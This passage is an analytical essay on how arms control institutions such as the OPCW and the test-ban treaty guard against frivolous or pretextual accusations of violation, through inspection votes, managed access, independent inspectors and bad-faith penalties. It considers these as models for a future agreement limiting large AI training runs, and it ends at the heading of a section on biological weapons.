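# Institutional checks on frivolous and pretextual accusations of treaty violation

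## What makes an accusation frivolous or pretextual, and where can an institution check it?

Any member of a treaty that bans or limits weapons can accuse another of cheating, and states sometimes do so on weak evidence or for purposes that have little to do with the treaty. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. China replied that the United States was fabricating a pretext to resume its own testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Arms control negotiators have devised four checks on frivolous or pretextual accusations: votes that can stop an inspection, findings that only a body of member states can make, inspectors who take no instructions from the accuser, and penalties for accusing in bad faith.

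These checks might serve as models for an international agreement on dangerous AI, which would probably restrict the training of the most powerful AI models and the large collections of specialised chips needed for it. A hidden training run produces no seismic waves or chemical residue, so the first evidence of one would probably come from informants, intercepted messages or satellite images. Intelligence services gather such evidence and are reluctant to share it.

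### Four kinds of accusation

An accusation is sound when it is true and the accuser makes it on serious evidence, out of concern for the treaty. It is mistaken when the accuser makes it in good faith but it turns out to be false. A frivolous accusation has no serious factual basis. A pretextual accusation, true or false, serves to justify something, such as sanctions, espionage or war, that the accuser wants for another reason.

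An accusation can be true and still be pretextual if the government has a selfish reason for making it, as the table shows.

| | The accused state broke the treaty | The accused state did not break the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **The accuser is sincere** | Sound | Mistaken |
| **The accuser wants something else** | Pretextual and true | Pretextual and false |

Frivolous accusations have no cell of their own because they differ from the rest in the evidence the accuser has. A government that accuses a rival based on a rumour is being frivolous even if the rumour is true. The top row assumes the accuser had better evidence than that. Sincerity is a matter of degree, since most governments that report a rival's real violation are also glad to see the rival embarrassed.

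The American accusation over Sverdlovsk was sound. The United States raised questions about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in that Soviet city (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019, *Compliance and Enforcement*). The bacteria had leaked from a biological weapons plant, according to Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*.

In 1997 a mistaken American accusation looked like a pretext to Russia. On 18 August the CIA sent policymakers a classified alert that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon two days earlier on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to hear a strong complaint. The event had happened some 80 miles out to sea and was almost certainly an earthquake. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) traces the confusion largely to suspicious activity at the Russian test site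 on the same days. A clerical error added to it, because the alert gave the coordinates of an old Russian test instead of the event's likely location. Computers at an international monitoring centre near Washington had placed the event at sea about an hour after it happened, but the CIA took until November to announce that it was not a nuclear explosion, and still declined to call it an earthquake (Arms Control Today, *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion*, 1997). In the meantime, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*, a Russian spokesman linked the charges in the American press to the US Senate's debate on ratifying the test ban.

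The germ warfare charges of the Korean War were false, and the governments that made them spread them as propaganda. From 1951 the Soviet Union, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease with biological weapons, and millions of people in European capitals marched in protest. China and North Korea rejected all three of the World Health Organization's offers to investigate. Leitenberg's *Soviet, Chinese, and North Korean False Allegations of Biological Weapons Use* quotes a May 1953 message in which the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious". The posthumous memoir of a senior Chinese military doctor later described how people in the field had faked the evidence. An accuser can have worse aims than propaganda. An article in War on the Rocks suggested that Moscow, in its more recent accusations, may have been looking for a pretext to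 use chemical or biological weapons itself.

Clear examples of a true but pretextual accusation are hard to find, perhaps because people lose interest in the accuser's motive once the violation comes to light. The 2026 charge against China could turn out to be one. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Liang notes that the official who made the accusation brought up that announcement immediately beforehand. If China did test, and the United States raised the matter mainly to clear the way for its own tests, the charge was both true and pretextual. Nobody outside government can say at present whether both conditions hold. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors seismic signals, could neither confirm nor refute the test. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear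 test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that an American official declined to say whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

Disproving an allegation and exposing the accuser's motive are therefore separate tasks. A seismologist or a chemist can do the first, given access and a good enough signal. The second requires a judgement about what a government wants, which no laboratory can supply. Success at one does not settle the other. An inspection that finds nothing, for example, does not show whether the accuser lied, made a mistake, or was right about a violation that the accused state hid before the inspectors arrived.

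### The path of an accusation

Three organisations and one treaty supply most of the experience with these checks:

- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) assesses what states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspects sites and investigates alleged chemical attacks, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) outlines.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use.
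- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that listens for nuclear explosions.
- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate, so a member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, as Russia did in 2022.

An accusation pursued to the end passes through six stages, the first of which is private consultation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, members should try to settle doubts between themselves whenever possible, and a state has ten days to answer a request for clarification. The accuser can also send its question through the executive council, the smaller body of member states that makes an organisation's decisions between full conferences (at the IAEA, this is the Board of Governors).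 If the accuser has no satisfactory answer after 60 days, it can ask for a special session of the full membership.

None of the four checks operates at this stage, and perhaps none needs to, because an accuser that has made a mistake can still drop the matter without much embarrassment. But nobody can make a state start at this stage. The test-ban treaty has a similar consultation clause, and Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) asks whether states would ever agree on when they had made "every effort" to clear up a concern. In the Chinese case, the public accusation came in February. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October, the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites, according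 to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

If talks fail, the accuser can make a formal request, becoming the "requesting state". The strongest request under the Chemical Weapons Convention is for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of a single state. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern. If it relies on secret evidence, meaning intelligence it will not publish or show to the accused state for fear of exposing how it was obtained, it must decide at this stage how much to reveal.

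The next step, the decision to inspect, is the first point at which an institution can check an accusation. Under a blocking vote, as in the chemical treaty, the inspection goes ahead unless enough members of the executive council vote to stop it. Under an approval vote, it goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. Either way, the council must judge the request quickly and before anyone has seen the site.

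The charge against China cannot reach that stage because the test-ban treaty is not in force. The treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it cannot take effect until 44 particular states have ratified it, and as of February nine of those had not. The CTBTO (2026) reported that its sensors detected two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, both far below the size at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion. It added that the treaty's procedures for disputed claims can be used only once the treaty is in force.

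The second check is the technical secretariat, whose permanent international staff inspect, analyse and report, and may not take instructions from any government. Managed access protects the accused state during an inspection by letting it shield secrets unrelated to the treaty while still showing that it complies. British officials who ran practice inspections concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, according to the workshop proceedings *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, ed., 2002). Independent staff can also raise a concern that no state has voiced. In 1992, the IAEA noticed inconsistencies in North Korea's first report on its nuclear material that suggested the country had undeclared plutonium.

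Inspectors report facts, and somebody else has to decide whether those facts amount to a breach. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* says that this decision is ultimately political and falls to states. The third check is to reserve it for a collective finding, a formal decision by a body of member states. After a challenge inspection, the OPCW's executive council has to consider both whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. Those two questions correspond roughly to the columns and the rows of the table above, so the drafters of the chemical weapons treaty evidently saw that answering one does not settle the other.

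The last stage is consequences, which for a state in breach can include referral to the Security Council. The fourth check, penalties for bad faith, applies to the accuser at this stage, though most of its value would come much earlier, in deterring governments from making charges they cannot support.

### How a check fails

A check can let an abusive accusation through. Inspectors then enter sites that the accused state had good reason to keep closed, and the official inquiry lends legitimacy to a baseless charge. A check can also block a sound accusation, or deter the accuser from making it, so that a violator continues unchallenged.

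Deterrence of this kind leaves little evidence. In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. Tucker listed politics, the protection of intelligence sources, and fear that the other side would demand an inspection in return as considerations that weigh on any such request. Revill and colleagues noted that no state had used the procedure by 2019. That record would look the same whether the checks had deterred every abuser or whether they, or the other drawbacks of a request, had deterred every state with a real case.

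Tightening a check against one error usually makes the other more likely. If a council rejected every request whose evidence the requesting state would not publish, it would screen out rumours, but also true reports from informants whose lives depend on staying anonymous. Even without such a rule, an allegation that rests on classified information invites the charge of politicisation whatever its merits, as Revill and colleagues point out. Other states may struggle to distinguish a sincere accuser with secret evidence from a cynical one with none.

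The dilemma is old. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006) cites the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 defended a right to make war on rulers who oppress their own people. Grotius admitted that greedy states would use this right as a pretext, but held that a right does not lapse because wicked men abuse it. In the following century, Emer de Vattel objected that the doctrine "furnishes ambition with numberless pretexts". The drafters of the chemical treaty sided with Grotius on challenge inspections, keeping the right despite the risk of abuse and trying to police its use.

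An accuser may also choose not to use the procedure at all. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites without first requesting a challenge inspection of any of them. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the three, the Barzah research centre, twice and had seen nothing there inconsistent with the treaty. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three governments should have made the request, but allows that Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit and could have moved things out. The United States had also led the 2003 invasion of Iraq before international inspectors there had finished their work.

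All four checks affect only a state that wants something from the institution, whether access to a site, a finding in its favour or the standing that comes with either. An accuser with its own missiles and secret evidence may want none of these, and the harder the official route becomes, the less reason it has to use it. Goodman gives some reason to keep that route open. Drawing on empirical studies of how states go to war, Goodman argues that legalising humanitarian war should in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives, contrary to the usual objection that it would give aggressors a pretext. But inspections are very different from wars, and nobody can say whether the argument applies to them because there are no challenge inspections to study.

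## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention stop abusive inspection requests, and why has this never been tested?

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection easy to request and very hard to stop. The accused state's main protection is that it can shield its secrets from the inspectors during the inspection. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how these rules would work comes from the treaty text, practice inspections and a 2002 workshop.

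### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to request a challenge inspection in another member's territory or in any other place that member controls. The requesting state must "refrain from unfounded inspection requests", but the article does not define "unfounded" or set a standard of evidence for requests.

A state that wants an inspection must notify both the council and the Director-General at once. The Director-General, who heads the technical secretariat, checks that the request is complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the request to name the accused state, the point of entry (usually an airport) and the requesting state's observer, give the size and type of the site, and explain the suspected violation. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting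 state add it. Nothing in the text allows the Director-General to reject a complete request because the evidence looks weak.

Preparations for the inspection begin at once, and the council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop them. It may stop them only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". A pretextual request would presumably count as abusive, but the council would have to infer the motive from the request itself and from whatever its members already knew. It might not even know which site the requesting state wanted inspected, because that state can give the exact location later, as long as the accused state receives it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. Holding the location back gives a violator less time to clean up, but it also leaves the council with less information for judging the request.

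If the council does not stop the inspection, these limits apply:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns the location of the site | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry |
| The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the inspectors reach the point of entry |
| The inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after they reach the point of entry (24 hours for most declared sites) |
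| The inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they reach the point of entry |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to base |
| The accused state sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |

The 108 hours consist of 36 hours to reach the site and up to 72 hours of argument about its boundary. The accused state may propose a different boundary, but it has to enclose the whole area in the request. With the 12 hours' notice, the accused state has up to 120 hours, or five days, to prepare. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer who wrote the chapter on challenge inspections in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), found it hard to say whether five days was too long. Experts whom Asada cites believed that modern equipment could find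 traces of chemical weapons in a reaction vessel even after extensive cleaning, though the inspectors would still have to reach the right vessel.

After receiving the final report, the council considers whether the treaty was breached, whether the request fell within its scope, and whether the request was abusive. According to the workshop proceedings that Tucker edited, a finding of abuse would need a two-thirds majority and could lead the council to consider charging the requesting state for some of the inspection's cost.

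### Thirty-one votes out of 41

The council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, meaning at least 31, vote against it. The requesting and accused states may not vote, but any seats they hold still count toward the 41, so opponents need a larger share of the remaining members.

| Disputants with a seat on the council | Members able to vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Share of those able to vote | Members whose failure to vote against the inspection would save it |
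|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 76% | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 78% | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 79% | 9 |

Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as supporting the inspection. If both states in the dispute have seats on the council and nine other members are absent, the council cannot stop the inspection, however bad the request. Absences are quite likely, because the council has only half a day to decide. Participants in the 2002 workshop pointed out that many representatives worked in Brussels, while the OPCW is in The Hague, and that diplomats might not get instructions from their capitals in time. If the council did not meet at all, the inspection would go ahead. Asada concluded that an inspection would follow a request "almost automatically".

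The blocking vote is thus a weak check on a well-connected accuser. A large power with a dozen reliable allies on the council can count on them to defeat it. The vote could stop a request so poor that even the requesting state's allies would not protect it, or a request from a state with very few allies.

For the Syrian case from 2018, for example, Greengarden lists 12 council members that would probably have supported a request, including the United States, Britain and France. If none of the 12 had voted to stop the inspection, its opponents would have had at most 29 votes, two short of the number they needed.

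Greengarden also expects that the council would have blocked a retaliatory request from Syria as frivolous. That is doubtful, because the request would have needed only 11 members not to vote to block it, and the accused government's own seat would have counted as one of them. The rule protects a request from the accused state's friends, whether the request is American or Syrian.

### A rehearsal with secret evidence

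In May 2002, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies at the Monterey Institute, an American research centre, brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to talk through a prepared scenario for a first challenge inspection. They discussed each stage from several points of view, including those of the two governments, the inspectors and the press.

In the scenario, the United States suspected a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex that an American company had built. An American paediatrician who had worked in the country said that a man from the plant had told her it was making "gas warfare agents", but she did not know his name. In an intercepted phone call, two managers argued about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order. Infrared images showed unusual activity at night. The United States therefore had a serious case, but it also had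 an obvious ulterior motive, because the country's government had seized American companies and was selling weapons to rebels in neighbouring countries, some of which were American allies.

The scenario's documents show that the United States chose to disclose little of this. The inspectors' mandate bases the concern only on a report by an American citizen and some photographs, and does not mention the intercepted call. The council's deadline expired at 7:45 p.m., and the accused state learned the site's location at 4 a.m. the next day.

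The inspection went ahead because the scenario's author had decided that the council would not have the votes to stop it, so the exercise did not test how real governments would vote. Based on the voting rule, the participants judged a block "extremely unlikely, albeit not impossible". They came from Canada, South Africa, the United States and five Western European countries. None came from China, India, Iran or Russia, whose diplomats might have had more to say about what makes a request abusive.

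They did not think the requesting state would have to reveal much. The treaty requires only a "concern", so the request could fall far short of proof and need not identify any source. They assumed anything the council learned would reach its member governments and probably leak. They advised relying on press reports and other public material as far as possible, and briefing important allies privately beforehand.

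The inspectors would need much more detail, because the fictional complex had about 50 structures and a team with 84 hours could not search them all properly. The participants expected the requesting state to pass on this detail in confidence, largely through its observer, and wanted the inspectors to keep it out of their report.

This arrangement would protect informants, but it would weaken the council's check on the accuser. The council, which can stop the inspection, would see the vaguest version of the evidence. The inspectors would see a fuller version, but they could not call off the inspection if the evidence turned out to be weak.

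In the scenario, the accused state used all of its 108 hours, sent every worker home except the manager, and refused to let the inspectors sample what looked like drums of chemical waste. The inspectors found no banned chemicals but could not resolve all their doubts. The deputy foreign minister then called the request frivolous and abusive and demanded damages. Greengarden points out that a guilty government might well behave like this, but so might an innocent one that resented the accusation.

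### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Because the vote would rarely stop a request, an accused state that suspects espionage has to rely on managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings or rooms rather than see them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only a single inspector to part of the site. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation.

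The rules on inspectors also protect against abuse. Nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot join the team. Inspectors may not look for or record clearly irrelevant information, and they must discard any they collect by accident.

The British government tried out these methods on its own sensitive sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told the 2002 workshop that access to such sites should have limits and needed careful preparation. Staff who did not know an answer did better to find it than to guess. Hosts gained credibility by being open wherever they had nothing to hide, which presumably made it easier to ask for trust where they did. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors grew suspicious and felt that it was leading them.

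The requesting state's observer is a weak point in these protections, since the observer works for the accuser and does not have the inspectors' duty of confidentiality. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection and kept their secrets, but they lost the public argument when the observer called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. An accused state may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

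Managed access can also help a violator. In the workshop's scenario, the accused state let the inspectors into five randomly chosen rooms out of the 15 in a research laboratory. If the banned work occupied one room, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three. Some participants thought random selection was the wrong method for a laboratory because it works best on buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several said the inspectors should have walked through the whole building before choosing the five rooms themselves.

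Chemical analysis raises a similar problem. The OPCW used software that hid part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At its strictest setting, it reported only whether a sample contained one of the most tightly controlled chemicals, without identifying it. According to Tucker, the chemist could not tell whether the match was exact or even whether the machine was working properly. Such software would help an innocent company, but it also makes a clean result less convincing, and an innocent state needs convincing evidence to clear its name.

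### Why no state has asked

Robert Mathews recalls in another chapter of Thakur and Haru that in 1992 some of those who followed the negotiations expected at least three or four requests a year. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that there had been none by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. No request appears to have become public since.

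Governments have voiced suspicions in that time. At the treaty's 2003 review conference, the United States said that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapon and named Sudan as a concern. Cuba accused the United States of violations at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these accusations led to a request for an inspection. Governments seldom explain why they did not act, so the reasons that follow are mostly inferences by lawyers and former officials.

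The risk of retaliation gave the United States good reason not to request an inspection of Iran. When it accused Iran of violations in 2003, Iran immediately accused it of violations in return. An Iranian request for an inspection could have been awkward, because a 1998 American law allows the president to refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right, so a president who used the law would, as Asada observes, put the United States in breach.

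Cuba had an unusually strong legal position. Asada notes that Cuba could have requested an inspection of the base even though it lies on Cuban soil, and that the United States would have had no legal way to refuse. Cuba may have held back because it feared an American request in return, or because it had too little evidence. In the second case, the procedure usefully kept a weak accusation out of the formal channel, though Cuba could still make it in public.

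Tucker thought that the need to protect sources might explain American restraint over Iran, according to Greengarden. The workshop's advice makes this reason look weaker, since a request can be vague and need not name a source. But inspectors who head straight for one building may still show the accused state what an informant knew, and that may be enough to identify the informant.

An inspection could end inconclusively. The workshop participants thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors away from a store of filled chemical shells, because obstruction would do it less harm than discovery. They expected an inspection to find at most "a whiff of cordite". Many people would take finding nothing as proof of innocence, and Asada argues that the United States would then find it harder to justify acting alone against the suspect. During the negotiations, the United States opposed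 letting the council rule on whether a violation had occurred. The final text says only that the council shall "address" the question.

Of the reasons no state has requested a challenge inspection, the risk that inspectors will find nothing is probably the most important for understanding bad-faith accusations. A government that wants a pretext for sanctions or war has a lot to lose from such a finding, and should expect one if it knows its evidence is thin. This risk may therefore discourage pretextual requests better than the blocking vote does. But it also gives a sincere accuser a reason not to request an inspection if it expects the violator to hide everything.

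Requesting a challenge inspection carries a stigma. John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, complained in 2002 that some governments treated such inspections as "tantamount to an abuse of political power". India compared them to entering someone else's house, which should not become "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". Many developing countries regard an inspection as a last resort after consultation has failed. The European Union replies that consultation is optional. This seems legally correct, since the negotiators replaced the words "shall make every effort" with "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". But it may not help much politically, because the workshop participants thought that many countries would take a request without prior talks as a "slap in the face".

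The stigma of requesting a challenge inspection also grows with time. By 2002, inspectors had carried out hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspections, and the participants no longer thought anyone could call a challenge inspection a normal part of the system. The first government to request one will attract far more attention than it would have in 1998.

The OPCW says that members have asked for other kinds of mission instead of challenge inspections, and lists operations over the previous decade in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Some were technical assistance visits, in which a state invites experts to its own territory, for example to identify a poison. Inviting inspectors in is much less confrontational than sending them to a rival. Russia seems to be taking a similar route now. It regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and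 Izvestia's *Следствие везли* (2026) reports that Russia expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, though the type of visit is unclear.

These missions cannot fully explain the lack of challenge inspections, because members had already gone well over a decade without requesting one before most of the missions took place. An invited visit helps a victim prove that an attack happened, but it doesn't let inspectors reach a hidden factory in another country, and the American concern about Iran was that it was secretly producing and storing weapons.

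No single reason explains every case. Fear of retaliation and of an inspection that finds nothing fits the United States and Iran best, and the stigma probably made both fears worse. The blocking vote does not appear to have stopped any government, since one with even modest support could expect its request to survive.

### Would an inspection have served better than missiles in 2018?

Greengarden makes the most detailed case for a particular request, an inspection in Syria. The OPCW's investigators could go to places that the chlorine attack on Douma might have affected, but these did not normally include the factories and stores where the weapons came from, which a challenge inspection could have visited. The three governments aimed 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre alone, so they must have known its location precisely enough to fill in a request. Public evidence of chemical attacks,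 including thousands of videos, would also have reduced the need to disclose intelligence.

A request for a challenge inspection would have given Syria much less time to prepare than the five weeks or more it had before the OPCW's first visit to Barzah in 2017. The OPCW had given ten days' notice of that visit, but Syria postponed it on security grounds, and the inspectors did not cover every area when they arrived. Under the rules, a challenge inspection would have taken at most 204 hours, or eight and a half days, from notice to finish, unless Syria agreed to an extension or disobeyed.

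Greengarden, however, overstates the effect of the rules on monitoring exits when he says they would have prevented Syria from moving weapons undetected. Syria could have learned the location 12 hours before the inspectors landed and not had to record traffic until 12 hours after, which would have left a full day unrecorded. It would then have kept the records itself until the inspectors reached the site. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Even after the inspectors took over, they could not have searched private cars leaving the site.

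Finding chlorine would not have proved much either, because it is an ordinary industrial chemical, and holding it breaks the treaty only if the owner means to use it as a weapon. Greengarden accepts that Syria might also have refused to let the inspectors in.

The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon defended the strikes as a response to Syria's repeated use of chemical weapons, and an inspection would not have punished anyone for Douma. But it could have tested the narrower claim that these three sites belonged to a weapons programme, and on that point Greengarden's case is strong. The missiles damaged the evidence at Barzah and left the dispute unresolved.

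Events since the fall of the Assad government support the suspicion that Syria had kept part of its chemical arsenal, though they do not show what was at Barzah in April 2018. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the new authorities have destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under a resumed OPCW programme, the first such work since 2014. In July, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

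### Can an unused power deter?

Defenders of challenge inspections can reply that the inspections can deter violations without ever being used. A government considering a secret chemical weapons plant has to reckon with the chance that any other member of the treaty could have inspectors sent there within days. If that risk stops it from building the plant, there will be nothing to inspect, so the absence of challenge inspections may mean that the threat of them has worked.

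The British government was not convinced by this. It wanted to make inspections more routine, arguing that they would deter violations better if governments used them regularly wherever they had serious concerns. The Syrian case supports the British view. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, so the possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter it. But Syria is only one case, and its government was fighting a civil war. If the threat did deter other states, there would be no evidence of it.

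The threat also depends on the OPCW's ability to respond in time. The OPCW says it remains ready and continues to train inspectors in realistic exercises. But by its own count, as of May 2025, 51 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had not provided information about radio frequencies. It was also still asking governments for aircraft at short notice. Its finances have since worsened. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause the work in Syria. The 2002 workshop noted that challenge inspections had no budget of their own, so a large one would use up money for routine inspections.

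Asada proposed that a state set a precedent by requesting an inspection of a friendly country over some technical question. The treaty's wording allows this, since a request can concern "any questions" about possible non-compliance. A friendly inspection would show whether the council could meet within 12 hours and whether the inspectors could keep to their timetable, but not how the council treats an accuser it distrusts. The workshop participants wanted one or two inspections a year, but warned that a request without a real foundation could do as much damage as having no inspections.

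## Should an inspection need approval before it starts?

An approval vote protects an accused state much more than a blocking vote, whether or not the state has broken the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires approval, and so did parts of a draft agreement on biological weapons that collapsed in 2001. Neither has taken effect, so any comparison with the chemical treaty has to rely on the texts, the arguments made at the time and some arithmetic. Other agreements skip the vote and give each state a yearly allowance of inspections.

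### Thirty votes within 96 hours

The test-ban treaty, whose text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), lets any member request an inspection under Article IV to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place. The request must be based on technical evidence from the treaty's own sensors, from a state's "national technical means" (such as satellites and its own seismometers), or from both, so an informant's report would not be enough by itself.

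The treaty's protocol lists what else the request must contain, including the estimated place and time of the event, a map of the area to inspect, and all the data behind the request. The requesting state must also report the results of any consultation with the accused state or explain why it did not consult, as Chalmers and Wingo note in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2024). This rule was a compromise. India, Israel and Pakistan had wanted consultation to be compulsory before the council considered a request, but other governments feared the delay because some of the signs that inspectors look for soon fade.

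The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The executive council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, eight times as long as the chemical treaty allows, so it should have the accused state's answer before it votes. Under paragraph 46, the inspection needs "at least 30 affirmative votes" from the council's 51 members. If it falls short, all preparations stop. The requesting and accused states can join the discussion but cannot vote.

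Six regions share the 51 seats. The three largest are Africa (10), North America and Western Europe (10), and Latin America and the Caribbean (9). Their combined 29 votes are too few to approve an inspection, so starting one requires support from at least four regions.

Once an inspection has started, the treaty uses a mixture of approval and blocking votes:

| Decision | What happens if nobody votes | Votes needed to change that |
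|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | It does not start | 30 |
| Continue after the inspectors' first report, due within 25 days of approval | It continues | 26 |
| Drill for samples | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 |
| End early because the inspectors recommend it | It ends | 34 |

The second and last rows give the accused state protection that the chemical treaty lacks. If a request looked convincing at first but the inspectors have found nothing after three weeks, 26 council members can end the inspection. The inspectors can also recommend stopping later, and only two-thirds of the council can overrule them.

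No council has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. The organisation preparing for it has run large field exercises, but these cover the inspectors' work, not the council's vote. Chalmers and Wingo cite a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the council might demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection.

The American charge against China shows how hard approval could be to get. If the treaty had been in force in February 2026, the United States would have had to persuade 30 other governments. Its public evidence was two faint seismic signals, by then more than five years old. It could also have shown the council secret evidence, but Chalmers and Wingo note that other governments may not understand or trust such evidence.

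### The smallest group that can stop an inspection

Suppose a council has *n* seats, and an inspection goes ahead unless *b* members vote to stop it. Any *n* − *b* + 1 members can then ensure that it goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

If an inspection needs *a* votes from a body of *n* members before it can start, any *n* − *a* + 1 members can block it by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. At least *a* members must vote in favour to ensure that it goes ahead.

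| | Chemical treaty (blocking vote) | Test-ban treaty (approval vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Council seats | 41 | 51 |
| Votes required | 31 to stop | 30 to start |
| Smallest group that can stop an inspection | 31, by voting against it | 22, by withholding support |
| The same, if both disputants have seats | 31 | 20 |
| Smallest group that can guarantee an inspection | 11, by not voting against it | 30, by voting for it |
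| The same, if both disputants have seats | 9 | 30 |

If every member always voted yes or no, a rule that lets members block an inspection would be interchangeable with one that requires their approval. The chemical treaty's blocking rule would be the same as requiring approval from 11 of the 41 members. The two kinds of rule differ only when some members do not vote, which helps the accuser under a blocking rule and the accused state under an approval rule. Many members might not vote in a dispute between great powers, since governments with ties to both sides have good reason to avoid taking a position.

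The voting threshold matters just as much. Accusers would get inspections far more easily under a treaty that required approval from a quarter of its council than under one that let a bare majority block them.

### What a bloc of 15 votes can do

Suppose both states in the dispute have seats on the council, and one is a great power with 15 reliable allies there. This is realistic for the test-ban treaty, which reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states chosen largely for their nuclear capabilities.

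In the first case, the great power is the accused state. Under the chemical treaty, 39 members can vote. The great power's 15 allies vote to stop the inspection, but they need 16 more votes from the 24 uncommitted members, who would have to side openly with the accused state. Under the test-ban treaty, 49 members can vote and 34 of them are uncommitted. The accuser needs 30 of those 34 votes, so five abstentions are enough to prevent the inspection.

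If the great power is instead the accuser, its opponents under the chemical treaty can gather at most 24 votes, seven short of the 31 needed to block an inspection, so the inspection is certain to go ahead. Under the test-ban treaty, its 15 allies provide half the votes needed to approve an inspection, and the accuser must win the other 15 from the 34 uncommitted members.

| The state with 15 allies | Chemical treaty | Test-ban treaty |
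|---|---|---|
| The accused state | Stops the inspection if 16 of the 24 uncommitted members vote against it | Stops the inspection if 5 of the 34 uncommitted members withhold support |
| The accuser | Always gets the inspection | Gets the inspection if 15 of the 34 uncommitted members vote for it |

The test-ban rule would better restrain a great power that wanted a pretext, because that power would have to convince 15 governments outside its own bloc. But the same rule would come close to exempting the great power from inspection. Under the chemical rule, a great power is open to inspection but is also free to demand inspections of others. Drafters choosing between the rules are deciding whether they fear a powerful accuser more than a powerful violator, and the same few states are likely to be both.

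### The dispute over biological weapons

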